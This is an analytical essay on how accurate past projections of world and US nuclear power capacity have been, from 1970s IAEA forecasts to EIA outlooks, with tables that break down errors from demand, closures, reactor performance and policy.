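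The IEA did worse than the no-change benchmark in both cases, but the Institute's result depends on whether the idle reactors are counted. If they are, the Institute missed by 2.4 GW and the benchmark by 42.6 GW. If they are not, the Institute missed by 25.2 GW and the benchmark by 19.8 GW, because the Institute had in effect projected growth of 45 GW and the operating fleet grew by 20 GW. The count without idle reactors is arguably more relevant for a report about uranium demand.

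The Institute does better against a benchmark that extends the growth of the 1990s. Capacity grew by 31.8 GW in that decade, and continuing at that rate would have brought it to 413.5 GW in 2020. The Institute came closer than this extrapolation on both counts, but the IEA did not on either.

Nobody in 2000 could have foreseen the accident, which worsened the Institute's score but improved the IEA's from −18% to −13%. The error in a single target year therefore cannot separate good judgement from luck.

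The association's figure for the outcome is also slightly uncertain. It now gives 398 GW for 2020, but at the time it reported 392 GW (World Nuclear Association, 2021). The Institute's projection was within 1% of both figures, below 398 GW but above 392 GW.

A larger problem is how the association chose the comparison. The association, the Uranium Institute's successor, used the IEA's 2000 edition as an example of that agency's past performance. It disclosed in its notes that its own total for 2020 includes Japan's idle reactors and that the IEA's total is gross. But a critic could have picked other editions and reached a different conclusion. A table in Nuclear Engineering International's *WEO 2004 Installed capacity reference scenario* shows that the IEA's 2004 edition projected 382 GW for 2020. The association's 2015 edition projected 404 GW in its reference scenario. With idle reactors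 counted, both projections were off by 3%, the IEA's too low and the association's too high.

The association's 2015 edition made a projection only five years ahead, yet its error was larger than that of the Institute's 20-year projection. Projections normally get easier as the target year approaches, so this suggests that the Institute's earlier success was partly luck.

The association and its predecessor also published many projections, any of which could have turned out to be close. Perera's *The front end at the cutting edge* (2001) describes the 2001 edition as the tenth in their series of fuel reports, with scenarios running to 2020. World Nuclear News' *World Nuclear Association sees upturn in uranium demand* (2019) describes the 2019 edition as the nineteenth, so there were ten regular editions from 2001 to 2019, besides the 2000 update that the association chose. If each of those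 ten had an independent 10% chance of coming within 1% of the outcome, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. The editions are not independent, which lowers that figure, but the 2001 and 2019 editions each had three scenarios, which raises it. An organisation with only moderate forecasting ability could therefore quite easily find one old projection of its own that looks almost perfect and one from a rival that looks very inaccurate.

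## How far off were the projections of the 1970s?

Definitions matter much less for the projections of the mid-1970s, which were too high by a factor of two within five years and by a factor of ten within 25. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975) gives the IAEA's figures. Its reference case has world capacity growing from 92 GW at the end of 1975 to 3,600 GW at the end of 2000, and its accelerated case reaches 5,300 GW. It also gives a range of 2,450 to 3,950 GW for 2000 from the US Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975. The paper's table dates this range to December 1974, but the report cited for it, the Commission's *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000*, came out in February 1974.

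In the table below, the number in brackets is the projected capacity divided by the actual capacity.

| Year-end | Actual (GW) | IAEA reference case (GW) | IAEA accelerated case (GW) | Atomic Energy Commission range (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 133.0 | 255 (1.9) | 287 (2.2) | 198–269 (1.5–2.0) |
| 1985 | 245.8 | 663 (2.7) | 850 (3.5) | 521–695 (2.1–2.8) |
| 1990 | 318.2 | 1,355 (4.3) | 1,844 (5.8) | 1,050–1,475 (3.3–4.6) |
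| 2000 | 350.0 | 3,600 (10.3) | 5,300 (15.1) | 2,450–3,950 (7.0–11.3) |

The actual capacity figures are the IAEA's current ones. The IAEA (2001) first reported 351 GW for the end of 2000, so its later revisions do not affect the comparison.

The error grew steadily with the forecast horizon. The reference case was already 30% too high for the end of 1975, the year of publication, presumably because utilities had not finished some of the plants due that year. From then on, the ratio of projected to actual capacity rose by about 8% a year, whether measured to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 2000. Goodman and Krymm expected annual growth to slow from about 23% in the late 1970s to 10% in the 1990s, but it slowed from about 14% to 1%. They overestimated growth by a similar amount in each period, and over 25 years this compounded into a tenfold error for 2000.

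The reference case should be judged as a forecast, because the same article lists almost identical numbers as the IAEA's "most likely" estimates. Goodman and Krymm also wrote that caution called for a probable minimum and a maximum, and they used the reference case as the minimum. All four outcomes in the table fell below it, so the range contained none of them. The accelerated case should be judged less strictly, because they called it hypothetical and meant it to show how much fuel the industry might conceivably need.

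The Atomic Energy Commission projected 850 to 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity for the United States in 2000, but the actual figure was 98 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The projection was 9 to 14 times too high, compared with 6 to 10 times for the rest of the world.

### How the IAEA reached 3,600 GW

Before the oil crisis, forecasters widely expected electricity use in the mature industrial countries to keep growing by 7% or 8% a year for the rest of the century, doubling roughly every ten years. Goodman and Krymm acknowledged that the crisis had made demand much harder to predict, but they seem to have kept roughly the same growth rate. They put 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity at close to 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The accelerated case, in which reactors make up 60% of capacity, implies nearly the same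 total. Krymm and Charpentier's 1980 IAEA article, *Nuclear Power Development*, gives the world's total capacity in 1978 as 1,830 GW. Reaching 9,000 GW by 2000 would have taken growth of 7.5% a year from that level.

The expected nuclear share came from a comparison of fuel costs. The price of oil had quadrupled over the winter of 1973–74. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear fuel to cost no more than 0.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, even if the price of uranium tripled and the price of enrichment doubled, compared with 1.6 cents for fuel oil. At a capacity factor of 65%, a reactor would save its owner almost $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity. They calculated that these savings would repay the extra cost of building a reactor within three or four years. On cost alone, every new base-load plant (one that runs around the clock) on a large grid should be nuclear from 1980, until reactors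 made up about 60% of capacity and generated more than 80% of electricity.

Goodman and Krymm qualified this result by listing finance, licensing, public attitudes and government commitment as constraints. Reactors needed a great deal of capital just when inflation and interest rates were peaking, and many developing countries could not find the foreign exchange. Goodman and Krymm also knew that nuclear forecasts had a poor record, since they printed a table of the sharply changing American forecasts for 1980. Others at the agency were cautious too. In early 1975 the IAEA wrote that the euphoria of the 1950s had given way to doubts and then to a defensive attitude, and it expected nuclear power's share of electricity to remain modest in 1985.

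The constraints made too little difference to the projections. The accelerated case assumed that the constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. The reference case kept them, which lowered projected capacity in 2000 by about a third, from 5,300 to 3,600 GW. Actual capacity was 93% below the accelerated case. Goodman and Krymm admitted that nobody could yet quantify several of the constraints, so they had no good way of knowing whether a third was enough.

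They also used three methods for different groups of countries, and the results for 1990 allow a rough comparison. The actual figures below come from the regional shares in *The future role of nuclear power in the global energy balance* (Semenov, Guthrie and Tatsuta, 1991), which are shares of a world total of 326 GW, the IAEA's count at the time. The groups may not match exactly.

| Country group | Basis of the 1975 estimate | Projected for 1990 (GW) | Actual (GW) | Ratio |
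|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members | Analyses by national experts | 983 | 265 | 3.7 |
| Centrally planned economies, without China | Government plans, plus an extrapolation for the Soviet Union | 246 | 42 | 5.8 |
| Developing countries | An IAEA market survey, with missions to eleven countries | 126 | 18 | 7.0 |

The national experts' projections had the smallest percentage errors, but their countries still account for about 70% of the total shortfall in gigawatts. Goodman and Krymm supplemented the Soviet government's plans by assuming that the Soviet nuclear programme would keep its past relationship to the American one. Any overestimate for the United States therefore carried over into the Soviet figure.

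### Too much electricity or too large a share?

A projection of nuclear capacity is the product of two others:

nuclear capacity = total generating capacity × nuclear share

To see which part of the projection was wrong, we can estimate the world's actual total generating capacity in 2000 from the electricity it produced. Reactors produced 2,444 TWh that year, and Nuclear Engineering International gives their share of the world's electricity as 15.9%, so all plants together produced about 15,400 TWh. In 1980 the world's plants ran at an average of 48% of full power, according to figures in *Nuclear power development*, a 1981 article by Eklund, the IAEA's Director General. At that rate, producing 15,400 TWh would take about 3,700 GW of capacity.

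| For 2000 | Implied by the 1975 reference case | Actual | Ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | c. 9,000 GW | c. 3,700 GW | 2.4 | 0.89 |
| Nuclear share of capacity | c. 40% | c. 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.44 |
| Nuclear capacity | 3,600 GW | 350 GW | 10.3 | 2.33 |

Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so the log error can be divided between the two causes. Overestimating total capacity accounts for almost two-fifths of it, and overestimating the nuclear share accounts for the rest. A projection that used the true total but kept the 40% share would have been about 1,480 GW, still more than four times the actual figure. The same calculation for generation, using the 70% capacity factor that Goodman and Krymm assumed for reactors, gives nearly the same split.

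This probably understates the effect of demand, however, because the two parts are linked. Utilities rarely scrap a working coal plant to make room for a reactor, so nuclear power gains share mainly when they need new plants. If demand grows slowly, utilities need fewer new plants, and nuclear power's share tends to grow more slowly too.

The effect of slow demand can be estimated roughly. The world had about 2,000 GW of capacity in 1980, so growth to 9,000 GW by 2000 would have added 7,000 GW, about 48% of it nuclear in the reference case. Capacity actually grew by only about 1,700 GW. If reactors had still supplied 48% of the growth, they would have added some 810 GW to the 133 GW already running, for a total of around 950 GW. Slow demand alone would therefore have lowered the figure from 3,600 to 950 GW, a little over half of the error in log terms. The remaining fall, from 950 to 350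 GW, happened because reactors supplied about 13% of the growth instead of 48%. This calculation ignores the replacement of old plants, but it suggests that slow demand and the smaller nuclear share contributed similar amounts to the error.

In *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power*, a 1989 IAEA article, Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues reported that electricity use in industrialised countries had grown by about 7% a year until the oil crisis and by 3% a year since. Over 25 years, consumption multiplies by 5.4 at 7% annual growth, but by only 2.1 at 3%. They blamed the cancellations and delays that followed on overoptimistic demand projections from the early 1970s, along with concerns about nuclear power itself.

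### France as a test

If cancelled reactors alone explained the errors, projections should have been accurate in countries that cancelled none. France comes close to that case. Its government decided on a large fleet of reactors in 1973–74, and the state utility EDF did not abandon a single order, according to *Nuclear Power*, a critical account by Global Chance, a French association of energy analysts. By 1985, EDF had built or ordered 54 of the 58 light water reactors it eventually ran.

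The demand forecasts behind France's nuclear programme were much too high. They came from a series of official reports, known as the PEON reports, which were based on the assumption that electricity use would roughly double every ten years. The 1973 report, which preceded the decision to build, projected 400 TWh for 1985 and 750 TWh for 2000. France used 303 TWh in 1985 and about 430 TWh in 2000.

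| Target year | Forecast in 1964 (TWh) | Forecast in 1973 (TWh) | Actual (TWh) | Error of the 1973 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 205 | 195 | 181 | +8% |
| 1980 | 290 | 280 | 249 | +12% |
| 1985 | 410 | 400 | 303 | +32% |
| 2000 | – | 750 | 430 | +74% |

The forecast of consumption in 1985 hardly changed between 1964 and 1973. This was understandable, since consumption in 1970 had been only 7% below the 1964 forecast. The experts began to lower the 1985 forecast after the oil crisis, but their 1976 figure of 365 TWh was still 20% too high.

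Goodman and Krymm had named France and Japan as countries likely to meet the conditions of their accelerated case. They were right about France's nuclear share. Semenov and colleagues reported that reactors supplied 75% of the country's electricity in 1990. But in the last PEON reports, from the end of the 1970s, French experts projected 158 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, including about 40 GW of fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile fuel than they consume. France's 58 reactors amounted to about 64 GW, only two-fifths of that projection, even though the country built everything it ordered.

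Demand does not explain the whole French error either. At a capacity factor of 65%, the projected 158 GW would generate about 900 TWh a year, more than the total consumption in even the 1973 forecast. The planners must have expected the reactors to run well below full power, expected France to export a lot of electricity, or failed to reconcile their capacity and demand projections.

The error affected France differently from countries that cancelled plants. Global Chance, which opposes the French nuclear programme, argues that it left France with a lasting surplus of nuclear capacity, which discouraged energy saving and renewable power. This assessment is not neutral, but a surplus is what one would expect when a utility completes plants ordered for demand that never arrives.

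### The same mistake in forecasts of all energy

Like nuclear planners, forecasters of total US energy use expected too much demand. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, compared old forecasts for 2000 with the outcome. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, by Dupree and West, assumed growth of 3.6% a year and projected 201 exajoules. Actual use was 103 exajoules, about half as much. Dupree lowered the forecast to 172 exajoules in 1975, which was still 67% too high. Actual use was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of 1970s forecasts that the US Department of Energy had collected.

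In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices that turned out to be about right for 2000, but their model projected energy consumption of 168 exajoules, 63% too much. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this kind match actual consumption only if the user enters prices several times higher than the real ones. The error therefore came from the model rather than the price assumptions. It allowed too little for people and firms learning to use energy more efficiently.

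A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future projected US energy use in 1980 almost exactly, but only because it expected too little growth in the 1960s and too much in the 1970s. Its medium projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, 37% too high.

Errors in forecasting electricity use distorted nuclear projections more than errors in forecasting total energy use. Craig and colleagues describe how Chauncey Starr, an American energy analyst, extrapolated the historical rise in the share of energy used to make electricity. The trend implied a share of 50% in 2000, but the actual share was 33%. Applied to a forecast of total energy use that was already twice the actual figure, such a trend would make the forecast of energy used for electricity about three times too high. Craig and colleagues think that such extrapolation, combined with optimistic estimates of reactor costs, led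 to the huge overestimates of how many nuclear plants would be built. They also regard a 1962 Atomic Energy Commission forecast of rapid electricity growth as an attempt to sell reactors.

In the 1970s, the California Energy Commission correctly predicted that growth in electricity demand was likely to slow. Part of its reasoning was that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so this source of growth was running out. Fitting a line to past consumption would not have shown this.

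Larger models did not necessarily produce more accurate projections. *Energy in a Finite World*, published in 1981 by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, examined the world's energy future to 2030. The study took seven years, cost about $6.5 million and involved more than 140 scientists. Its computer models produced a high and a low scenario, which implied building a nuclear plant every few days for half a century.

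Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, found that simple calculations from the input assumptions gave nearly the same energy supplies as the models, and that the results were very sensitive to small changes in those assumptions. Because the models calculated the cheapest mix of plants, the large role of breeder reactors depended on a 2% cost advantage that the IIASA team had assumed 25 years into the future. Keepin (1984) developed both criticisms in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, published in *Policy Sciences*, where Brian Wynne also criticised how the team had derived and presented the scenarios.

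Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, replied for the IIASA team that Keepin had misunderstood the models, which were meant to keep a mass of assumptions consistent, not to forecast. They said it was well known that models of this type switch abruptly to whichever option is slightly cheaper. They also objected that limits on mining and imports would stop coal from simply replacing reactors in Western Europe and Japan, whatever the costs. This is a reasonable defence of the models as a bookkeeping device, but in making it Häfele and Rogner concede that the large nuclear contribution came mostly from the judgements the team fed in. The scale of the modelling therefore added little evidence that the contribution was likely.

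Leo Schrattenholzer, a member of the original team, later checked the scenarios in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993). He found that the low scenario had followed total energy use quite well up to 1990 and agreed with newer projections for later years. Its largest error was in nuclear power. Its nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times the median in a 1992 poll of energy forecasters, although its figures for the 1980s had not been too high. The 2020 comparison is only with other forecasts, but it is informative because the low scenario avoided most of the error in total energy demand and still gave nuclear power far too large a share.

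### When the projections came down

The IAEA made the largest cut to its projections within five years. In their 1980 article, Krymm and Charpentier projected 1,030 to 1,650 GW of nuclear capacity for 2000, less than half of what Krymm and Goodman had projected in 1975. They lowered the estimate of total generating capacity from about 9,000 GW to between 5,230 and 6,200 GW, and the nuclear share from about 40% to between 20% and 27%. The new nuclear range was still three to five times too high.

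Krymm and Charpentier already had evidence that their projection was too high. Their table shows that orders had fallen from 52 reactors in 1974 to nine in 1978. To get from the low end of their range for 1985, 289 GW, to the low end for 2000, the industry would have had to complete about 49 GW a year for 15 years. Utilities had ordered more than that in only one year, 1974, and in 1977 they ordered 13.6 GW. Krymm and Charpentier argued that the drop in orders had human and political causes, not economic ones. They hoped that oil shortages and a fairer comparison of risks would bring a more rational attitude. Their projection therefore depended on a recovery in orders that had not begun.

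Projections for nearer years were much better by 1981. Eklund then expected 458 GW in 1990, about a third of the 1975 figure, and the IAEA later counted 326 GW. His total for all kinds of power plants was 28% too high, but his nuclear share, 13%, was close to the actual 12%. Most of the remaining error therefore came from overestimating demand, presumably because the reactors already under construction limited how wrong anyone could be about the nuclear share. Eklund also thought developments over the next five years were foreseeable "with a rather high degree of accuracy", but his figure for 1985, 310 GW, was 26% too high.

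By 1981 the earlier projections had affected the fuel industry. Goodman and Krymm had wanted prospectors to raise uranium discoveries from 65,000 tonnes a year to 230,000 by 1990. In 1981 Eklund described a mining industry with too much capacity and much less demand than it had expected. The real price of uranium had fallen by more than half since 1978. Eklund also warned of a coming surplus in uranium enrichment if companies built all the plants they had committed to. The 1975 article had raised concerns about shortages of both uranium and enrichment.

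The cuts continued more slowly through the 1980s. Semenov and colleagues reported in 1989 that the IAEA had cut its low estimate for 2000 by about 300 GW between its 1980 and 1987 projections. The 1987 low estimate for 2005 was 503 GW, at least a third more than the world's actual capacity that year. In 1991 Semenov and colleagues acknowledged that growth had consistently been lower than forecast. Even their much-reduced low case for 2010, 456 GW, was 23% higher than the actual figure of 370.9 GW.

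## When and why did agencies project too little nuclear power?

By 2000, some forecasters had gone from expecting too much nuclear power to expecting too little. The EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2000* projected that world capacity would rise from 349 GW in 1998 to 368 GW in 2010 and then fall to 303 GW in 2020, because the United States and other rich countries would close reactors faster than Asian countries built them. Actual capacity in 2020 was 392.6 GW, or 369.8 GW without Japan's idle reactors. The IEA's 2000 projection also assumed far too many closures.

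The EIA then raised its projection for 2020 five editions in a row. It projected 351 GW in 2001, and its *World Energy Consumption, 1970-2020* gives 359 GW for the 2002 edition. The projection rose to 383 GW in the *International Energy Outlook 2003*, 401 GW in the *International Energy Outlook 2004* and 411 GW in the *International Energy Outlook 2005*.

| Edition | World capacity in 2020 (GW) | Error with idle reactors counted | Error with idle reactors left out | US capacity in 2020 (GW) |
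|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 303.3 | −23% | −18% | 57.0 |
| 2001 | 351 | −11% | −5% | c. 72 |
| 2002 | 359 | −9% | −3% | c. 88 |
| 2003 | 382.5 | −3% | +3% | 99.6 |
| 2004 | 400.7 | +2% | +8% | 102.6 |
| 2005 | 411.0 | +5% | +11% | 102.7 |
| Actual | 392.6 or 369.8 | – | – | c. 97 |

The count that includes idle reactors is more comparable to the EIA's projections, because the EIA projected operable capacity and took its historical figures from IAEA reactor lists that then included idle reactors. By that count, the first four editions were too low and the last two slightly too high. Without idle reactors, the 2002 edition was the most accurate. By either count, the 2000 edition was much less accurate than assuming capacity would stay at about 350 GW, which is effectively what the 2001 edition projected.

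The 2000 edition also had a low case of 193 GW and a high case of 406 GW, and the outcome fell between them. But its ranges were too low for the two countries that contributed most to the error. The EIA projected 44 to 71 GW for the United States, which had about 97 GW, and 9 to 21 GW for China, which had 47.5 GW.

### Closures decide the result when nobody is building

American utilities had no reactors on order in 2000, so a projection for the United States depended almost entirely on when forecasters expected the country's 100 or so existing reactors to close. US regulators first license a reactor for 40 years and can then renew the licence for another 20. A reactor that opened in 1975 would close before 2020 unless its owner renewed the licence, so renewing it would add as much to projected capacity for 2020 as building a new plant of the same size.

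The EIA assumed that the owners of only 11 US reactors would renew their licences and that 13 other reactors would close before their licences ran out. It made these assumptions because it expected ageing plants to cost more to maintain each year, until building a new gas plant became cheaper. Even in its high case, where it assumed that ageing would have limited effects, the EIA projected that the United States would lose more than a quarter of its nuclear capacity by 2020.

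The same chapter of the 2000 edition contained evidence against this assumption. Boston Edison's parent company had just sold the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to Entergy, which already ran several reactors, and other experienced operators were bidding for other plants. The EIA noted that these buyers expected to cut costs and that owners of older plants might now sell them instead of closing them. It evidently thought the sales were too recent to change the reference case much.

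The EIA raised its projection within two years. EIA (2001) projected a slower decline in nuclear generation, partly because it had lowered the assumed cost of keeping existing plants running. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the EIA now expected 88 of the 98 GW of US capacity to remain in 2020, 22% more than it had projected a year earlier. The magazine added that owners might eventually renew the licences of up to 90% of operating plants. By 2004 the EIA also expected higher gas prices, and its reference case no longer had any US reactors closing by 2025.

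That was too optimistic, though by much less. Gas became cheap instead, and American owners closed 5.3 GW of capacity between 2013 and 2018. The EIA had not allowed for this, since its 2003, 2004 and 2005 editions each give the same US capacity in the low, reference and high cases. Nuclear Engineering International complained in 2005 that this made the world totals in the low and high cases almost meaningless. It also pointed out that people in the industry had begun to expect most US owners to seek renewals several years before the EIA did. The EIA could have corrected much of the US error earlier by asking the owners.

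Closures are only part of the explanation. The table below breaks down the projections for 2020 by region and counts Japan's idle reactors in the actual figures.

| Region | 2000 edition (GW) | 2003 edition (GW) | 2005 edition (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 68.4 | 115.5 | 118.6 | 111.7 |
| Japan | 43.8 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 31.7 |
| China | 17.6 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 47.5 |
| Rest of the world | 173.5 | 198.2 | 220.1 | 201.7 |

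The United States accounts for about 40 GW of the 2000 edition's 89 GW shortfall and China for another 30 GW. The EIA underestimated how much China would build in all of these editions. Its caution was understandable in 2000, because Chinese officials had just announced that they would order no reactors for three years. But even its 2005 "strong nuclear power revival" case gave China only 23 GW in 2020, less than half its actual capacity. The 2005 projection of the world total looked accurate largely because the EIA overestimated capacity in Japan and elsewhere, which offset the underestimate for China.

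### More electricity from the same reactors

In *Comparisons With Other Forecasts, and Performance of Past IEO Forecasts* (2005), an appendix to that year's International Energy Outlook, the EIA found that its projections of nuclear energy for 2000 had been consistently too low, mainly because they underestimated US nuclear power. Even the 1999 edition had expected US nuclear power to begin declining. The EIA traced this pessimism to its 1990 edition, when the Chernobyl accident and the problem of nuclear waste had made the outlook seem poor. It said it could not have anticipated then that plants would have their operating lives extended or would generate more electricity with less downtime.

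Life extensions cannot have had much direct effect on output in 2000, because most US reactors opened after 1969 and their first 40-year licences still had years left. Better performance must explain much more of the error.

Suppose a country has 100 GW of reactors and never builds another. At a capacity factor of 67%, they generate 100 × 8.76 × 0.67, or 587 TWh a year. If better maintenance and shorter refuelling stops raise the capacity factor to 81%, they generate 710 TWh. The extra 123 TWh is what 21 new 1 GW reactors would have produced at the old capacity factor. A forecaster who predicted the capacity correctly but assumed the old capacity factor would underestimate generation by 17%.

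In the United States, too, nuclear output grew much faster than capacity. According to the EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, US reactors generated 674 TWh in 1998 and 780 TWh in 2002, an increase of 16%. Capacity grew by less than 2% over the same period, from 97.1 to 98.7 GW. The capacity factor therefore rose from about 79% to 90%.

A forecaster who underestimates reactor performance will also tend to overestimate closures, and both mistakes reduce projected generation. A reactor that runs 90% of the time earns more than one that runs 70% of the time, while many of its costs, such as staff and security, stay much the same, so its owner has a better reason to renew the licence.

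Forecasters can also overcorrect. The 2004 edition's capacity figure for 2020 was only 2% too high when idle reactors are counted, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that the edition projected 3,032 TWh of generation, 19% above the actual 2,553 TWh. That projection implied that the world's reactors would run at an average of 86% of capacity, which left no allowance for a country shutting down most of its fleet, as Japan did. FMLink's *EIA projects strong growth in world energy demand* quotes a projection of 2,582 TWh from an earlier edition, probably that of 2001, which was only about 1% too high. If it was the 2001 edition, its generation figure was far more accurate than the 2004 edition's, even though its capacity figure was 11% too low.

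### The American decline that did not happen

In January 2019 the EIA again projected a steep fall in US nuclear power. *Despite closures, U.S. nuclear electricity generation in 2018 surpassed its previous peak* (2019) reports that reactors generated a record 807 TWh in 2018, and that in the Reference case of the *Annual Energy Outlook 2019* output falls by 17% by 2025, to about 670 TWh. The EIA thought output was unlikely to exceed the 2018 peak in the coming decades, but it reached 809 TWh in 2019.

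In 2025, US reactors generated around 780 TWh, about 3% less than in 2018. The projection was therefore about 14% too low, while assuming no change from 2018 would have given a figure 3% too high.

The EIA listed twelve reactors, with 10.5 GW of capacity, that owners planned to close by 2025. It also expected two new reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, to add 2.2 GW in 2021 and 2022. At the 2018 capacity factor of 92.6%, each gigawatt generates 8.1 TWh a year, and we can use this rate to roughly break down the error.

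| | Projected (TWh) | Actual (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2018 | 807 | 807 |
| The twelve announced closures | −85 | c. −40 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | +18 | +18 |
| Other closures and changes in performance | c. −70 | c. −5 |
| Generation in 2025 | c. 670 | c. 780 |

The Vogtle reactors account for none of the difference, because the projection and the actual figure both include them. They opened in 2023 and 2024, later than the EIA expected but before the target year. Their generation is part of the reason output fell so little.

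Six of the twelve reactors closed, including Pilgrim and both reactors at Indian Point in New York. The other six kept running and account for about 45 TWh of the 110 TWh error. Two of them, at Diablo Canyon in California, stayed open because the state legislature reversed the closure in 2022. The other four belonged to one company in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Ohio passed a subsidy for its two reactors in 2019, and the company withdrew its plan to close them. In 2020 it also withdrew its plan to close the two in Pennsylvania, citing the state's plan to join a regional carbon market. Ohio then repealed the subsidy after a bribery scandal, before the plants had received any of it, and Pennsylvania never took part in the market. All four reactors still kept running, helped by higher electricity prices and, later, a federal tax credit for existing reactors.

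Beyond the announced closures, the EIA projected a further decline of about 70 TWh, the largest part of the total. Most of this presumably came from plants that the EIA's model closes because it calculates they will lose money. Some of those plants might well have closed without government support. In 2020 the owner of the Byron and Dresden plants in Illinois announced that it would shut them in 2021, but it reversed the decision when the state passed a support law that year. Their four reactors generate about 34 TWh a year.

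### How much was policy?

If state support kept all ten reactors open, it accounts for about 80 of the 110 TWh, or just over 70% of the error. This is probably near the upper end for named plants, because the Ohio and Pennsylvania reactors stayed open without the money their owner had been counting on. Support in other states, though, may have prevented closures that were never announced. Public policy was probably the main reason the 2019 projection failed, but electricity prices also mattered.

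EIA (2005) explains that the law requires the agency to be policy neutral, so its projections leave out policy changes that governments have not yet made. It gives the example of a 1978 law that restricted the use of natural gas in power plants. Gas use rose sharply after Congress repealed the law in 1987, and projections made before or just after the repeal were much too low for gas use in 2000.

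The EIA had good reason to stay neutral and not guess which laws would pass, but it could have added a case showing the effect of more state support. Its *Nuclear Power Outlook* (2018) reported that laws in New York and Illinois had already reversed decisions to close five plants, and that Connecticut, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio were considering similar measures. It also tested how gas prices, operating costs and carbon fees would change the projection. In the Reference case, owners closed 26 GW by 2050, compared with 50 GW if gas stayed cheap. The article named state price support as an uncertainty that its cases did not address.

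Policy explains much less of the error in the 2000 edition. The United States already had a procedure for renewing licences, and the EIA had included some renewals, but it underestimated how many owners would find renewal worthwhile. Its errors for the United States were mostly about costs and performance, although China's expansion did depend on government decisions.

### Does a warning count as an error?

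Nuclear Engineering International suggested in 2004 that projections work better as warnings than as predictions. If analysts project a uranium shortage, mining companies may open new mines and prevent it. The projection then looks wrong, even though it was useful and would have been right if everyone had ignored it. The same could apply to a projected decline in nuclear power that persuades a state to keep its reactors open.

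The argument requires somebody to have acted because of the projection. In the United States, plant owners announced closures and asked for help, and legislators passed state laws in response to the threat of losing particular plants, jobs and tax revenue. The EIA used the same announcements to make its projection, so legislators would probably have acted much the same way if it had published nothing.

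A projection that proved too low should stay in the record as an error, even if it was wrong because people heeded it as a warning. Excusing such cases would distort the average, since publishers could use this excuse for almost any projection that proved too low but rarely for one that proved too high.

It is still reasonable to judge the warning separately, by asking what would have happened under the laws of 2018. If the ten reactors had closed and nothing else had changed, output in 2025 would have been about 700 TWh, and the projection of 670 TWh would have been only 4% too low. The projection was a fairly good description of what would happen if states did nothing more, provided that all ten reactors would have closed.

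## How have the projections of the 2000s expansion fared?

The IAEA became more optimistic about nuclear power in the early 2000s, at about the same time as the EIA. The low case in its 2000 edition had world capacity falling to 300 GW by 2020. The low case for 2020 rose to 416 GW in the 2005 edition and 453 GW in the 2010 edition. Actual capacity in 2020 was 392.6 GW, or 369.8 GW without Japan's idle reactors, so in ten years the agency moved its low case from far below the outcome to far above it.

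The IAEA's *Nuclear's Great Expectations* (2008) explains the agency's optimism. Hans-Holger Rogner, who headed its energy planning section, pointed to better reactor performance, a good safety record, expensive gas and coal, and concern about energy security and the environment. China and India were planning major expansions, and interest was reviving in Britain and the United States. But the statement also reported that nuclear power's share of world electricity had slipped from 15% to 14% in 2007, mainly because an earthquake had shut a seven-reactor plant in Japan. It added that gains in capacity factor, part of the better performance Rogner cited, seemed to have levelled off.

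Despite the 2008 financial crisis, the IAEA raised its 2030 projections by another 8% in 2009, partly because its experts thought governments and companies were becoming more committed to their plans. There was some evidence for this, as the number of reactors under construction rose from 29 at the end of 2006 to 55 at the end of 2009. But no new reactor joined the grid in 2008, for the first time in at least 40 years.

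The low case was also less cautious than its description suggests. According to the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2030* (2008), it assumed that public opposition, slow growth in electricity demand, a lack of finance and other existing barriers would persist in most countries. It still projected that capacity would grow by 27% by 2030, after growth of only about 6% between 2000 and 2007. The 2009 edition called the low case "conservative but plausible".

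### What it would take to reach the low cases for 2030

At the end of 2025, the world had 377.1 GW of operating capacity, or 396.8 GW including suspended reactors. The table below shows how much new capacity utilities would have to connect each year from 2026 to 2030 to reach each edition's low case. It assumes that owners close 2.9 GW a year, as they did in 2024.

| Edition | Low and high cases for 2030 (GW) | New capacity needed per year if suspended reactors stay shut (GW) | New capacity needed per year if all of them restart (GW) |
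|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 418–640 | 11 | 7 |
| 2006 | 414–679 | 10 | 6 |
| 2007 | 447–679 | 17 | 13 |
| 2008 | 473–748 | 22 | 18 |
| 2009 | c. 510–810 | 30 | 26 |
| 2010 | 546–803 | 37 | 33 |
| 2011 | 501–746 | 28 | 24 |

The 2007 figures come from an IAEA statement. Its high case is identical to the 2006 edition's, so the agency may have repeated the older number.

Utilities connected 6.8 GW of new nuclear capacity in 2024, and the annual record, set in the mid-1980s, is about 31 GW. The low cases from 2005 and 2006 can still just be met, but only if Japan and India restart every suspended reactor and utilities keep connecting new capacity at the 2024 rate. Meeting the 2007 low case would take about twice that rate, even with all the restarts. To meet the 2010 low case, the industry would have to beat its annual record five years in a row. None of the high cases is realistic any more, since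 even the lowest, 640 GW, would take more than 50 GW a year.

### How often did outcomes fall within the range?

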